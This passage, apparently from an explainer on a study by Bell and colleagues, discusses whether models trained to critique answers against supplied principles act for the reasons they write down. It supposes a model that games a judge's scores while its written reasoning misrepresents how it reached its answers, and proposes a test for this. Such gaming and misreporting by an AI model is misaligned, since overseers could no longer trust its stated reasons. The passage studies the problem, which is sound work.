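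The results also don't establish that the models act for the reasons they write down. The principles do affect the models' behavior, since the models' criticisms usually lead to revisions and different principles lead to different answers. But Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to produce answers the judge scores highly while its written reasoning misrepresents how it reached them. In Maya's case, the assistant might write that it refused to lie because Tom was relying on her, when it had only learned that answers mentioning trust score well. We could test this by changing whether Tom is relying on her, keeping the wording about trust, and seeing whether the assistant's answer changes.

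The models also didn't follow every principle they were given. When given deliberately harmful principles, they complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time, so some of their priorities came from earlier training and not from the supplied principles. Someone who read only those principles and the model's written reasoning could miss the consideration that decided the answer.
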